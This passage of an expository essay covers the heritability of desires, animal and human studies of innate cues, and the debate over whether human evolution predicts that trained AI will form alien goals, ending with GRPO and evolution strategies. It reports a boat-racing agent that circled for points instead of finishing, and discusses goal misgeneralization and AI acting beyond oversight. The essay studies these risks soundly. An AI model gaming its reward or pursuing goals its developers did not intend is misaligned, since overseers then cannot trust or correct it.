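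Twin estimates also depend on several other assumptions listed in *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, including that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins, and that genes don't have very different effects in different environments. The choice of formula makes some difference too. For cognitive traits, *Missing compared to what* reports a heritability of 0.55 when it is calculated from twin correlations and 0.47 when it comes from the original studies' models. Estimates from different sets of twins can differ by more than that. In *Mapping the heritability of disease*, the average heritability of the conditions studied was 0.445 in Danish twins, compared with 0.593 in the earlier collection of twin studies.

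### Why a heritable desire can still be a learned one

In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer warns against thinking of heritability as an evolved biological parameter that researchers are trying to measure. Heritability describes why people in a population differ from one another, which can have little to do with how any one of them develops.

*Heritability* uses the number of arms people have as an example. Genes build arms, but this number can have low heritability because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident. Divorce is heritable, presumably because genes affect personality, looks and so on. It is hard to imagine genes specifying divorce itself, which depends so much on law and custom. Byrnes also repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's thought experiment about a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. Genes for red hair would correlate with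 low IQ scores there, even if they had no direct effect on the brain.

A learned shard can be heritable for similar reasons. Suppose people's liking for cake is the sum of two independent parts, the strength of their innate reward for sweetness and the effect of their experience with cake. If each part has a variance of 4, and differences in the reward are entirely genetic, heritability is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. With simple additive genetics and no shared environment, identical twins would correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25. These correlations are close to the actual figures for personality, even though the example includes no gene for liking cake.

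Now suppose everyone has the same innate reward for sweetness. The heritability of liking cake falls to zero, although people still like cake because of that reward. So heritability doesn't measure how much genes contribute to a desire or how much of its detail they specify.

In reply to Miller, Pope roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He thought shard theory made claims about how genes influence values but didn't predict any particular heritability, though it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. Byrnes made a similar point about his own tastes. He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things. There obviously isn't a gene for each one, but genes that affect taste or a sense of beauty probably contribute to many of them.

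Miller also argued that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, whereas he thought shard theory implied that genetic influence should fade as people gain experience. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that people take time to find ways of living that suit their innate rewards. A child disposed towards authoritarian politics may never hear an argument for it at home, but will probably hear one eventually and find it attractive. Byrnes also expects some innate rewards to change with age, as those for sex do at puberty.

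Rising heritability therefore fits a theory in which people learn values from innate rewards that differ from person to person. But heritability does not always rise with age. When Polderman and colleagues combined all traits, they found that estimates of heritability fell after adolescence.

Twin studies refute a version of shard theory that Pope doesn't hold, in which everyone starts with the same rewards and differs only in experience. To find out how specific the innate part of a desire is, researchers need to control what an animal experiences, or at least measure the cues it responds to.

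### Snakes and flowers

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild usually fear snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually don't. In 1984 Susan Mineka and colleagues let six young laboratory-raised monkeys watch their wild-reared parents react to real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six developed an intense fear of snakes and were still afraid three months later.

So monkeys don't start life with a finished fear of snakes. Michael Cook and Mineka tested whether they learn to fear anything that frightens another monkey, in work published in 1989 and 1990. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting to different objects. In the 1989 experiments, each monkey watched one kind of tape for 12 sessions, showing either toy snakes, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. The viewers became afraid of the snakes and the crocodile but not of the flowers or the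 rabbit.

In 1990 Cook and Mineka showed monkeys, on a screen, another monkey reacting to a toy snake and to artificial flowers. One group saw it fear the snake and stay calm around the flowers, and learned to fear snakes. Another group saw the reverse and learned to fear neither. To check whether snakes were just easier to see on a screen, Cook and Mineka also used the two images as signals in a task that earned food. Monkeys learned the task at about the same rate with either image.

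These results count against two simple theories. If genes fully specified the fear, the laboratory monkeys should have had it before they saw any tapes. If monkeys learned to fear everything equally easily, the tapes with flowers should have taught them to fear flowers.

A snake has a typical shape that a circuit could detect from the eye's signals, so the results are compatible with information inaccessibility. They fit less well with Pope and Turner's description of the innate machinery as crude. The viewers weren't hurt and earned no reward, so shard theory can explain what they learned only if the sight of another monkey's fear acts as a penalty, and a much more effective one when the frightening object is a snake. Shard theorists can add such a mechanism, but their theory gave no reason to expect one.

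Some psychologists think that the innate part is a tendency to look at snakes rather than a readiness to fear them. People who notice snakes more often would have more chances to associate them with something frightening. The food task is some evidence against this, since monkeys that paid more attention to snakes should also have learned faster when a snake signalled food.

In 2013 Quan Van Le and colleagues recorded from neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, in macaques. Some responded more strongly and quickly to pictures of snakes than to monkey faces, monkey hands or geometric shapes. This makes an innate snake detector more plausible, though it doesn't settle whether genes specified those responses.

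### How people recognise siblings

A brother looks much like any other boy, so an innate response to siblings is harder for genes to specify than a fear of snakes, which have a typical shape.

In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides published a study of how people's brains might recognize siblings. They asked roughly 600 people about their childhoods and their siblings. They also measured how much people helped a sibling, how much the thought of sex with that sibling disgusted them, and how strongly they objected to incest between other siblings.

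Lieberman and colleagues expected two cues to matter. An older child may see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, so they have to rely on how long the two lived together while growing up.

The answers fitted this prediction. Among people who hadn't seen their sibling as a newborn with their mother, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more helpful to them and more disgusted by the thought of sex with them. For people who had seen this, the time spent living together made little difference. Conscious belief about who is a sibling doesn't explain the pattern well, because people presumably knew who their siblings were whether they had lived together for five years or fifteen.

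Shard theory easily explains part of this. Children who live together for longer have more rewarding experiences together, so they should become more willing to help each other. But this should apply to older siblings as well as younger ones. Rewarding experiences also don't explain the disgust, since close friends share many of them and don't usually find the thought of sex with each other repulsive. The evolutionary hypothesis predicted the whole pattern, so the study favours an innate mechanism more specific than anything in the juice story.

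The Westermarck effect doesn't show that genes can locate the concept of a sibling. The unrelated children who grew up together in kibbutzim presumably knew that they weren't siblings, so a mechanism that responded to the concept wouldn't have stopped them from being attracted to one another. The mechanism seems to respond to cues that were reliable in the past, as one would expect from Turner's argument.

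But these cues are more complex than simple sensations. To notice that her mother is caring for a newborn, a girl must have learned to recognise her mother. Her response then stays attached to that particular sibling for decades, as the sibling grows up and changes in appearance.

A reader of Turner's essay had proposed a similar mechanism, in which the brain stores the face it sees most often in early childhood and links it to reward. Turner accepted that genes could arrange this, but said the mechanism probably wouldn't locate the learned concept of family. The two sides agree on most of the mechanism. They differ over whether to call the resulting love of a sister evolved or learned, and it seems to be both.

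The study has weaknesses. It relied on self-reports, and siblings who spent less of their childhood together may differ in other ways, for example because their parents divorced. But the findings about helping have held up well. In 2016 Daniel Sznycer and colleagues reported six studies from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina that supported both cues. Seeing one's father care for the baby had no effect.

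### Byrnes's steering and learning parts

Byrnes proposes how a simple cue could attach an innate response to a learned concept. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume, and it starts with no useful knowledge. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits much more closely, and it issues rewards and controls reactions such as crying and salivating.

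The steering part has no direct access to the meaning of a thought. Byrnes thinks it gets around this by training predictors, called "thought assessors", in the learning part. When someone bites into a lemon, an innate circuit makes them salivate. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to come just before salivation, and later the thought of a lemon is enough to make their mouth water. Genes specified the reaction to acid on the tongue and where the predictor sends its output, but they didn't have to specify which neurons would encode lemons.

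The same mechanism could work for people. Suppose the steering part has a rough innate detector for faces and voices. Each time a child meets a friend, the detector fires, and a predictor strengthens its connection to whatever the child is thinking about, which includes the friend. If the predictor learns as fast as the animal's did in the berry example, its output for thoughts of the friend will be close to its maximum after ten meetings. The steering part can then respond when the child merely thinks of the friend.

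This would get around information inaccessibility, but imprecisely. The predictor would probably also respond to dolls and cartoon characters, as many people do. Another problem is that the detector does not fire when a child thinks about an absent friend. If the predictor treated every such case as an error, it would gradually unlearn the connection, so the brain would also need some control over when the predictor learns.

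This model more easily explains the behavior of the salt-starved rats, which was a problem for shard theory. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge described rats that had learned to associate a lever with a squirt of extremely salty water, which the rats found disgusting. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they hadn't yet tasted the salty water while short of salt.

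A theory based only on past rewards predicts that the rats would keep avoiding the lever. On Byrnes's account, the rats had learned to predict the taste of salt from the lever, and an innate circuit that monitors the body's need for salt changed its response to that prediction, so the rats didn't have to learn to want the lever.

His position is between the other two. He thinks adult desires are mostly learned and doesn't believe humans are genetically hardwired to fear death. But he thinks the innate circuits are more intricate than Pope and Turner's word "crude" suggests. He guesses that describing these circuits would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

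The social drives are the least certain part of the model. In 2024, Byrnes sketched a mechanism in which the steering part uses learned predictors to tell when someone is thinking about another person, and combines this with brief echoes of the other person's feelings. In two essays in 2025, he described drives that could result. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant when a friend is happy and unpleasant when a friend suffers. "Approval reward" makes it pleasant when others think well of us, and he believes it contributes to pride and the wish to follow social norms. These proposals would help fill shard theory's gap around social feelings, but no experiment has yet identified the whole circuit in humans.

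Neuroscientists have found brain cells that resemble some parts of the model. In 2025 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard described cells in the hypothalamus of mice that are active while a mouse is isolated, and others that become active when it rejoins its companions. Touch was an important signal. A need for company can therefore depend partly on touch, a sense that genes can easily connect to it, without any innate idea of a companion.

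Another finding makes the division between the two parts look less clear. In 2024 Gongchen Yu and colleagues reported that neurons in the superior colliculus, part of the macaque midbrain, respond preferentially to faces within about 40 milliseconds. Byrnes puts this kind of fast detector in the steering part. But when the researchers shut down the main relay from the eye to the cortex, the response almost disappeared, so the detector seems to depend on signals that pass through the early visual cortex. Either genes specify more of that cortex than Byrnes and Turner assume, or a supposedly innate detector relies partly on what the monkey has learned to see.

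## What human evolution shows about the goals of trained AI

People disagree about how many human desires genes can specify, but most people clearly don't want inclusive fitness for its own sake. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning about AI. Selection has favoured fitness for as long as there has been life, yet it produced people who want other things. A company that trains an AI to pursue some goal might likewise end up with an AI that wants something else.

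### A weak claim and a strong one

Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. They choose a loss function, a formula for how badly the system is doing, and a computer makes many small changes to the system's adjustable numbers, each chosen to lower the loss. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to gradient descent and fitness to the loss function.

The weak claim is that a system need not pursue the criterion it was selected or trained on. One example is enough to establish this, and humans are one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky uses this example to argue against the assumption that training an AI hard enough on a simple concept will make it want exactly that concept.

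Yudkowsky also believes the strong claim that training an AI on a goal will probably give it goals its developers would find alien. This is partly because he thinks human evolution is the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. He also argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that agrees with the loss function in every training case and differs elsewhere. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals do.

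He thinks this happened to people. Their behavior roughly served their fitness even after farming began. Then a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived in almost no time by the standards of natural selection, and the connection between their desires and their fitness broke.

Yudkowsky expected people to reply that gradient descent works differently from natural selection, and in *AGI Ruin* he called such replies rationalizations. He complained that people who make them rely on cases that never produced a general intelligence and give little weight to human evolution, the one case that did.

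But one case can't support much confidence. Suppose that evolution and AI training were two random draws from the same pool of optimization processes, and that we began with no idea how often such processes produce systems that pursue something else. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next case fails, after f failures in n cases, as

(f + 1)/(n + 2).

One failure in one case raises the estimated probability of failure in the next case from 1/2 to 2/3, and even that assumes evolution and AI training are alike in every way that matters. Most of Yudkowsky's confidence must therefore come from his theoretical reasons.

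Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, brought the comparison between human evolution and AI training to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained the main example from the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". A liking for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but they later invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became large when their technology improved, and he expects something similar to happen to AI systems that seem helpful today.

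### Pope's case for human learning

In 2022 Pope argued that anyone who wants to know how training shapes an AI's values should look at how rewards shape a person's values, and should mostly ignore evolution. He gave five reasons:

1. AI training is more like human learning than like evolution. Gradient descent changes the AI's own network, much as learning changes a person's own brain, whereas selection changes genes that then build a learner. Brains and AI models also have far more adjustable parts than a genome does, which matters a lot for how a system learns.
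2. There is more evidence from people. Billions of them have learned values, each with slightly different rewards and experiences, but the human species evolved only once.
3. These billions of lives cover a wider range of learning processes than a single evolutionary history does.
4. People are learning right now, so researchers can watch them and run experiments. Nobody knows exactly what selection favoured in the ancestral environment.
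5. Evolution could not have made people value fitness, because none of their ancestors had the concept.

The number of people makes the second reason look stronger than it is. People share most of their innate rewards, so they are far from independent cases. If outcomes correlate at ρ between any two people, then n people carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For very large n, this is close to 1/ρ. With an invented correlation of 0.2, eight billion people are worth about five independent cases. Five is still better than one, and Pope himself accepts that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

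The fourth reason is also limited, because Pope's comparison requires knowing both a child's innate rewards and the values that result. Researchers can watch a child learn, but they can't yet list those rewards.

The similarity between brains and AI models is probably the best of the five. Shard theorists think both start out largely random, learn through prediction and reinforcement, and take in a lot of language. Ordinary AI training has nothing like evolution's two levels of optimization.

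Pope also gave rough weights for how much each kind of evidence should influence someone's expectations about AI. He assigned about 60% to human learning, 4% to human evolution, and 36% to everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology, game theory and machine-learning results. He described these figures as not very deeply considered, and they don't measure how likely AI is to turn out well. In a later note, he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning theory and had shifted quite a lot of weight to machine-learning results, but he gave no new numbers.

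### Nothing for selection to work on

The fifth reason is different from the others, because it offers to explain why evolution failed. Selection can spread a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others. The geneticist George Price expressed this in an equation in 1970. If children inherit the trait exactly, then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is how many offspring it leaves, and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

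Let z stand for how much a person values fitness. Suppose two people with z = 1 have three children each, and two people with z = 0 have one child each. The average of z rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation. But if z is zero for everybody, the covariance between z and number of children is zero, and the average stays at zero no matter how useful the trait would have been. Pope thinks our ancestors were in this situation. They had never heard of genes, so none of them valued fitness more than anyone else did.

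Turner added that credit assignment can't build a shard around fitness in someone who never thinks about fitness. For selection to instil that value, some mutation would have had to make people more likely to think about fitness before they got a reward. It wouldn't have helped that their descendants could one day understand the idea.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that early humans couldn't infer from anything they saw or heard that DNA existed, or how their actions affected its spread. Their genes would have had to supply that knowledge, whereas people can learn about food and pain from their senses.

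This explains well why people aren't born wanting to maximize fitness, but not why their desire for children isn't much stronger. Our ancestors had ideas of babies, siblings and grandchildren, and some surely cared more about having a large family than others did, so selection could have acted on that difference. Perhaps it did, and stopped where a stronger desire would have done harm. A parent who wanted only more babies might have neglected the children they already had, or the neighbours whose help they needed.

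Language models read an enormous amount of text before anyone reinforces them for being helpful or honest. By then they have probably formed concepts of helpfulness and honesty, so training at least has something to attach values to. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, which is one reason evolution failed to make them value it. But a learner can have a concept without coming to care about it, just as many people today understand inclusive fitness and don't want it.

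It is also unclear which concepts an AI ought to care about. A reader told Pope that he valued philosophy and doing what is right, but that even professional philosophers disagree about what these are. If an AI can learn several competing concepts of what is right, learning them all doesn't determine which one it will value.

### Human learning as a warning

Pope's preferred evidence also supports the weak claim. He counts people as misaligned with their own reward circuitry because most of them wouldn't wirehead if it meant, for example, killing a family member. They acquired their values in surroundings that didn't offer this choice, and they still act on those values when they face it, even though they predictably get less reward as a result.

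He finds this less alarming than the evolutionary comparison because people's values have so much in common with what has rewarded them. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving this person great power would lead them to wipe dogs out. (He makes an exception for people who would ruin themselves by recklessly altering their own minds.)

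In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope went further and argued that contraception isn't an example of a trained system behaving differently in new surroundings. A woman who uses it today learned her values in the modern world, not the ancestral one, because her brain started learning afresh when she was born. Pope sees ancestral and modern people as separate training runs of a similar system on different data, so he expects them to behave differently.

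One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the selection of genes over many generations and the organisation of a brain over one lifetime both count as training. This seems right about the reward circuitry. Selection shaped the reward for sugar under one set of conditions, and the same genes now build it under another. But this carried a way of rewarding learners into new conditions, so the closest parallel in AI would be a reward function that developers tuned on some tasks and then used for very different ones. Evolution is therefore better evidence about the mistakes people can make in choosing rewards than about what a learner does with the rewards it gets.

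Another participant in the debate suggested a thought experiment for people who accept human learning, but not evolution, as a comparison for AI training. In it, a demigod named Ev designed the human brain about 100,000 years ago and wanted people to have high inclusive fitness. Unlike evolution, Ev has a goal. But if she can only choose people's rewards and leave them to learn, they may still care more about sweetness and company than about fitness. AI developers are in roughly her position, except that they can check on their creations more often.

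### Why human abilities jumped

Pope's 2023 essay is mainly about Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's abilities outrun its goals. Alignment researchers call one version of this the "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many new areas and its goals fail to keep up.

Pope explains the human case with culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. Nearly everything most animals learn is lost when they die, but humans began to pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning was passed on, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

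He argues that to repeat this, developers would have to create an inner learner whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process has, and let it run unsupervised. He compares worrying about this to studying a car company whose cars explode because it fits landmines instead of hubcaps. Other manufacturers should worry about fires, but they won't learn much from that company.

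He doesn't rule out sudden progress, which he thinks could come from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data. But he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one, and thinks developers could run experiments on it as it began.

This is a good reply to the historical part of Yudkowsky's argument, because it explains the jump in human abilities by a specific cause that ordinary AI training lacks. It is a weaker reply to the theoretical part, because training would still fail to correct a goal that differs from the loss function only in untested situations, whether abilities grow quickly or slowly.

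### Soares on diamonds and reflection

Soares also replied to shard theory in 2022, with several objections that don't depend on evolution. He was responding to Turner's proposal to train an AI to value diamonds by rewarding it in situations that involve diamonds until it forms a diamond-shard.

He thought that training concerned only with diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds. To make it think, developers would have to put it in situations that demand thinking. The rewards there would also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

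Even the goals connected with diamonds would probably be slightly wrong. The AI might come to care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than whether diamonds exist.

Soares's most serious objection is that nothing in Turner's proposal shows that an AI with many such goals would end up pursuing diamonds after reflecting on them. He uses people as an example. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this conflict might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby. People also don't always follow their strongest feeling. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but might side with the unease after thinking it over.

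Turner can't easily dispute this, since he guesses that shards eventually settle on a utility function through something like bargaining, and he can't say which one. But the diamond problem sets a very high standard. MIRI asked how to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, so an AI that made some diamonds and also did many other things would fail. An AI that cared about people as a dog lover cares about dogs would fail a similar test, but it might still be safe to live with.

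Soares doubts that, because he expects a powerful AI to push its goals to extremes where small differences matter. The best possible outcome for an AI with several slightly wrong goals would probably be a universe full of something that isn't diamond. One reader objected to this kind of argument by imagining a copy of himself who differed only in valuing coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it. It seems odd to say that they would become enemies as soon as they had the power to pursue what they wanted. The example works because the difference is small and leaves everything else they value in place. If the copy lacked any concern for other people, great power would make it very dangerous.

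### Evolution as one instance of something general

Some defenders think that critics pay too much attention to evolution. One of them points to an abstract argument that doesn't mention it. When a process adjusts a very complicated system until its loss is low, nobody can tell from the low loss how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. On this view, human evolution is just one piece of evidence for the argument.

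This is correct, and it supports the weak claim. To reach the strong claim, one also has to know which goals a learner is likely to form. Suppose D is the training data, and P(g) is how readily the learner forms a goal g before it sees any data. Among goals that fit the data equally well, the probability of ending up with g is

P(g | D) = P(g) / Σ P(g′),

where the sum runs over every goal g′ that fits, including g. Give the intended goal a P of 0.01. If a million rival goals also fit but have only 0.001 between them, the learner ends up with the intended goal about 91% of the time. If the rivals have 0.5 between them, this falls to about 2%. The number of rivals is the same in both cases, so what matters is how readily the learner forms them.

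In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, an optimist and a pessimist discuss the shortest program that correctly does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, for every input up to a googol (10^100). Countless programs give the same answers up to that point and wrong ones beyond it. The pessimist agrees that the shortest program would probably be right for larger inputs too, but he doubts that a preference for simple programs makes an AI want what its developers hoped it would want.

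The optimist replies that selection gave very sparse feedback on behaviour, only through which gene variants spread, so many different drives could satisfy it. Developers can supply billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which leaves much less room for strange solutions. The pessimist thinks this still isn't precise enough. If a good future requires 100 bits of information about an AI's goals, a random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 tries, and he expects current methods to supply only a few of those bits. He compares this to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays with a simple program trained on the surviving ones. The optimist suspects that a much wider range of goals would lead to a good future, and asks how much it would matter if a plausible approximation of the lost plays wasn't exactly right.

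In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased the 2025 book's core argument as the claim that knowing how training shaped a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in other circumstances. That claim alone wouldn't give us reason to expect an AI's goals to be alien. We should expect that only if most of the goals it could plausibly end up with are alien, and human evolution doesn't show whether they are.

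### Did humans fail at all?

Jacob Cannell denies that human evolution is an example of failed alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by how many copies of human genes exist, and scores humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He believes some people consciously aim at fitness, but thinks it doesn't matter that most don't, because an engineer should judge a design by its results. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find traces of intelligent species that had died out this way, such as ruined cities built by early elephants.

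A commenter objected that selection doesn't favour larger populations. It favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals. Suppose that carriers of a variant leave 1% more offspring than other members of their species, but the variant also harms everyone, for instance by making its carriers foul the water. If p is the fraction of the population that carries it, and universal carriage would cut everybody's offspring by 20%, then relative to an unaffected animal

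carriers leave 1.01 × (1 − 0.2p), and non-carriers leave 1 − 0.2p.

The ratio between them is always 1.01, so the variant spreads as fast as a harmless one with the same advantage. By the time everyone has it, the average number of offspring has fallen by about 19%. Selection has favoured the variant throughout, though it is a failure by Cannell's measure.

Cannell replied that the relative measure also gives absurd results. A variant that reduced a species from a million animals to ten, all of them carriers, would get a perfect score. He also argued that his comparison works with any reasonable measure, because the disaster people fear from AI is human extinction, and our species is not extinct.

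The commenter is right about how selection works. People knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes, so they don't value fitness as such. Most parents also don't seem to care about DNA for its own sake. Many would be content if their children could live on as uploaded minds with no genes. Another reader thought this proved little, because the ancestral record leaves open whether fitness was about genomes or about any pattern of information that parents pass on.

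Cannell is right that motives can differ from a criterion and still produce very good results by it, as they did for the simulated animals that disliked thirst. But this is also what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. To an observer 50,000 years ago, people would have seemed to be doing an excellent job of increasing their fitness. An AI that scored well throughout training while wanting something else would look equally successful.

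Other critics think people misdescribe what evolution selected for. A farmer who breeds cows for milk technically also selects for fitness, because the cows that give the most milk leave the most calves, but nobody concludes that the farmer has failed if the cows don't care about fitness. In these critics' view, selection favoured eating, mating and looking after children, and people still want to do these things. One critic adds that people limited their families through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception, and that foragers tend to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are an asset. People today may be responding to their circumstances much as their ancestors did.

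This makes the human record look far less like a collapse. However, anyone can make a process look successful by choosing its target after seeing the result. Developers usually say in advance what they want an AI to do, so they can't choose the target afterward.

### The book's critics and its defenders

The philosopher Will MacAskill, in his review of the 2025 book, thought the comparison with evolution was useful for explaining that training doesn't automatically produce what the trainer wanted, but a poor guide to how difficult alignment is. No one designed animals to pursue fitness in new surroundings, whereas developers are trying to make AI that behaves well in them. They can test an AI in many situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape its behaviour in detail, partly examine its internal workings, and train it away from seeking power.

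A reader of the book replied that MacAskill had treated the comparison as the whole argument. On this reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution only to show that the link between training and goals is complicated. They add that some complications are hard to spot or fix, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Another participant thought this reading was too generous, because the book never carefully explains what happens when developers can examine an AI and adjust its training along the way.

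If the defender is right about the book, evolution supports only the first step of its argument, and the conclusion depends on premises about how well developers can find and repair mistakes. MacAskill also disputed how strong that conclusion is. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that racing to build superintelligence carries at least a double-digit chance of ruin. In the discussion under it, MacAskill answered that the book had not argued for a 10% chance of ruin and that he had not been arguing against one.

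*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, another response to the fourth chapter, proposes that training an AI for a task is less like natural selection than like breeding animals, which has given people loyal dogs. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had suggested earlier that careful breeding for friendliness might keep working at levels of ability far beyond those of present humans.

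But breeding can also produce traits the breeder didn't want. According to *The Standard Analogy*, researchers who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate each other's larvae, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. A defender of the evolutionary comparison also objected that a breeder never gives dogs an enormous range of new options. Humans acquired such options through technology, and a powerful AI would acquire them by becoming able to act without human oversight. Developers can't realistically test that situation beforehand, just as nobody can stage a test of how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy.

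Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about differences in the book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. They accept that gradient descent and selection are very different, but argue that this makes human-like values less likely in AI. Selection had to encode its results in a small genome. Looking like a good friend was useful to our ancestors, and genes that built real friends were a simple way to achieve it. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate patterns of conversation, so it has less need for a simple solution. An AI can predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

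This is a serious reason to doubt that AI will acquire friendliness the way humans did. But it weakens the claim that evolution is good evidence about AI, because the more the differences between the two processes affect the values they produce, the less we can learn about one process from the results of the other. It also assumes that genes build friendliness fairly directly, which shard theorists deny.

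### What is left of the inference

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from 2026, recommends dropping the comparison. In its example, someone who knew nothing about a coming war might estimate its casualties from the average of past wars, but almost any direct information about the armies would be more useful. The post allows that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now study how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than an analogy.

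The post also argues that people compare the wrong things when they liken evolution to AI training. Selection shapes a genome, while AI training produces a particular network, which corresponds to one person's brain. No genome could guarantee that a person would want some highly abstract goal regardless of how they grew up. Expecting that of a genome is like expecting developers to get the AI they want by choosing its architecture and a few settings, without training it.

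In the comments, one reader responded to the common objection that evolution has no goals by pointing out that gradient descent has none either. Another noted that people have far more children than they would by chance but far fewer than they could, so whether they are aligned with fitness is a matter of interpretation. A third thought a person's rewards and learned values were a better comparison than evolution, and experiments on language models were better still.

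The post explicitly accepts the weak claim, as do Pope and MacAskill. The weak claim is enough to refute anyone who says an AI must want whatever its developers trained it to do. The strong claim might still be true, but human evolution gives little support for it. Selection had to work through genes, and it acted on ancestors who had no concept of fitness. Neither condition holds for a language model. Whether training tends to produce alien goals depends on which goals a language model forms most readily, which researchers can investigate by training and testing models.

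## What reinforcement builds in trained AI systems

Natural selection shaped what people find rewarding, and reward then shaped what each person came to want. Developers train AI systems by several methods, most of which resemble only one of these steps.

### Training before and after reading

The simplest method is reinforcement learning on a network that starts with random weights. This resembles the step from reward to learned values in a child. A programmer has to choose what the network is rewarded for, just as natural selection shaped what people find rewarding, and can choose badly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a network on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The network learned to steer the boat in circles, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race. The points were a poor guide to what the programmers wanted, a mismatch much like the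 gap between fitness and reward in people.

Language models first learn to predict a large amount of text, and developers then reinforce them for good answers. This also resembles the step from reward to values, but unlike a baby, a language model has already learned from text about rewards, cheating and villains. It is more like an adult who brings habits and ideas to a new job, where bonuses can strengthen them.

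Many of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores them. The score that matters for learning is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Answers that beat the average become more likely. If every answer earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn from and the model stops changing.

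### Evolution strategies

Some researchers train language models without gradients, by a method called evolution strategies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of models with billions of them. They made 30 copies of a model, added a little random noise to every weight in each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then changed the original model by

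change in θ = α × (1/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where θ stands for the weights, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, and Zᵢ is that copy's reward after the same adjustment that GRPO makes, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The model moves towards the noise in copies that did well and away from the noise in copies that did badly. Then the next 30 copies are variations on the new model.

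As their name suggests, evolution strategies resemble natural selection in having a population, random variation and something like fitness. But natural selection changes genes, which build an animal that goes on to learn. Evolution strategies change the finished network directly, with no evolved reward circuitry to train it, and no copy learns anything while it is being scored. The nearest thing in nature would be the evolution of animals born with all their behaviour fixed. In this respect evolution strategies are closer to GRPO, which also adjusts the network that does the task, than to human evolution.

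GRPO assigns credit by working backwards from the words the model produced to the weights that produced them, while evolution strategies only measure whether a random change to the whole network helped. Evolution strategies can therefore reward a pattern that runs across several answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them because its reward depends on how a model's answer compares with its separate report about its own knowledge.

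If the juice learner from earlier never had reward in mind, the REINFORCE rule left its setting for the thought of reward at exactly zero. Evolution strategies would still add noise to that setting. The noise wouldn't affect the score, so nothing would correct it, and the setting would drift at random.

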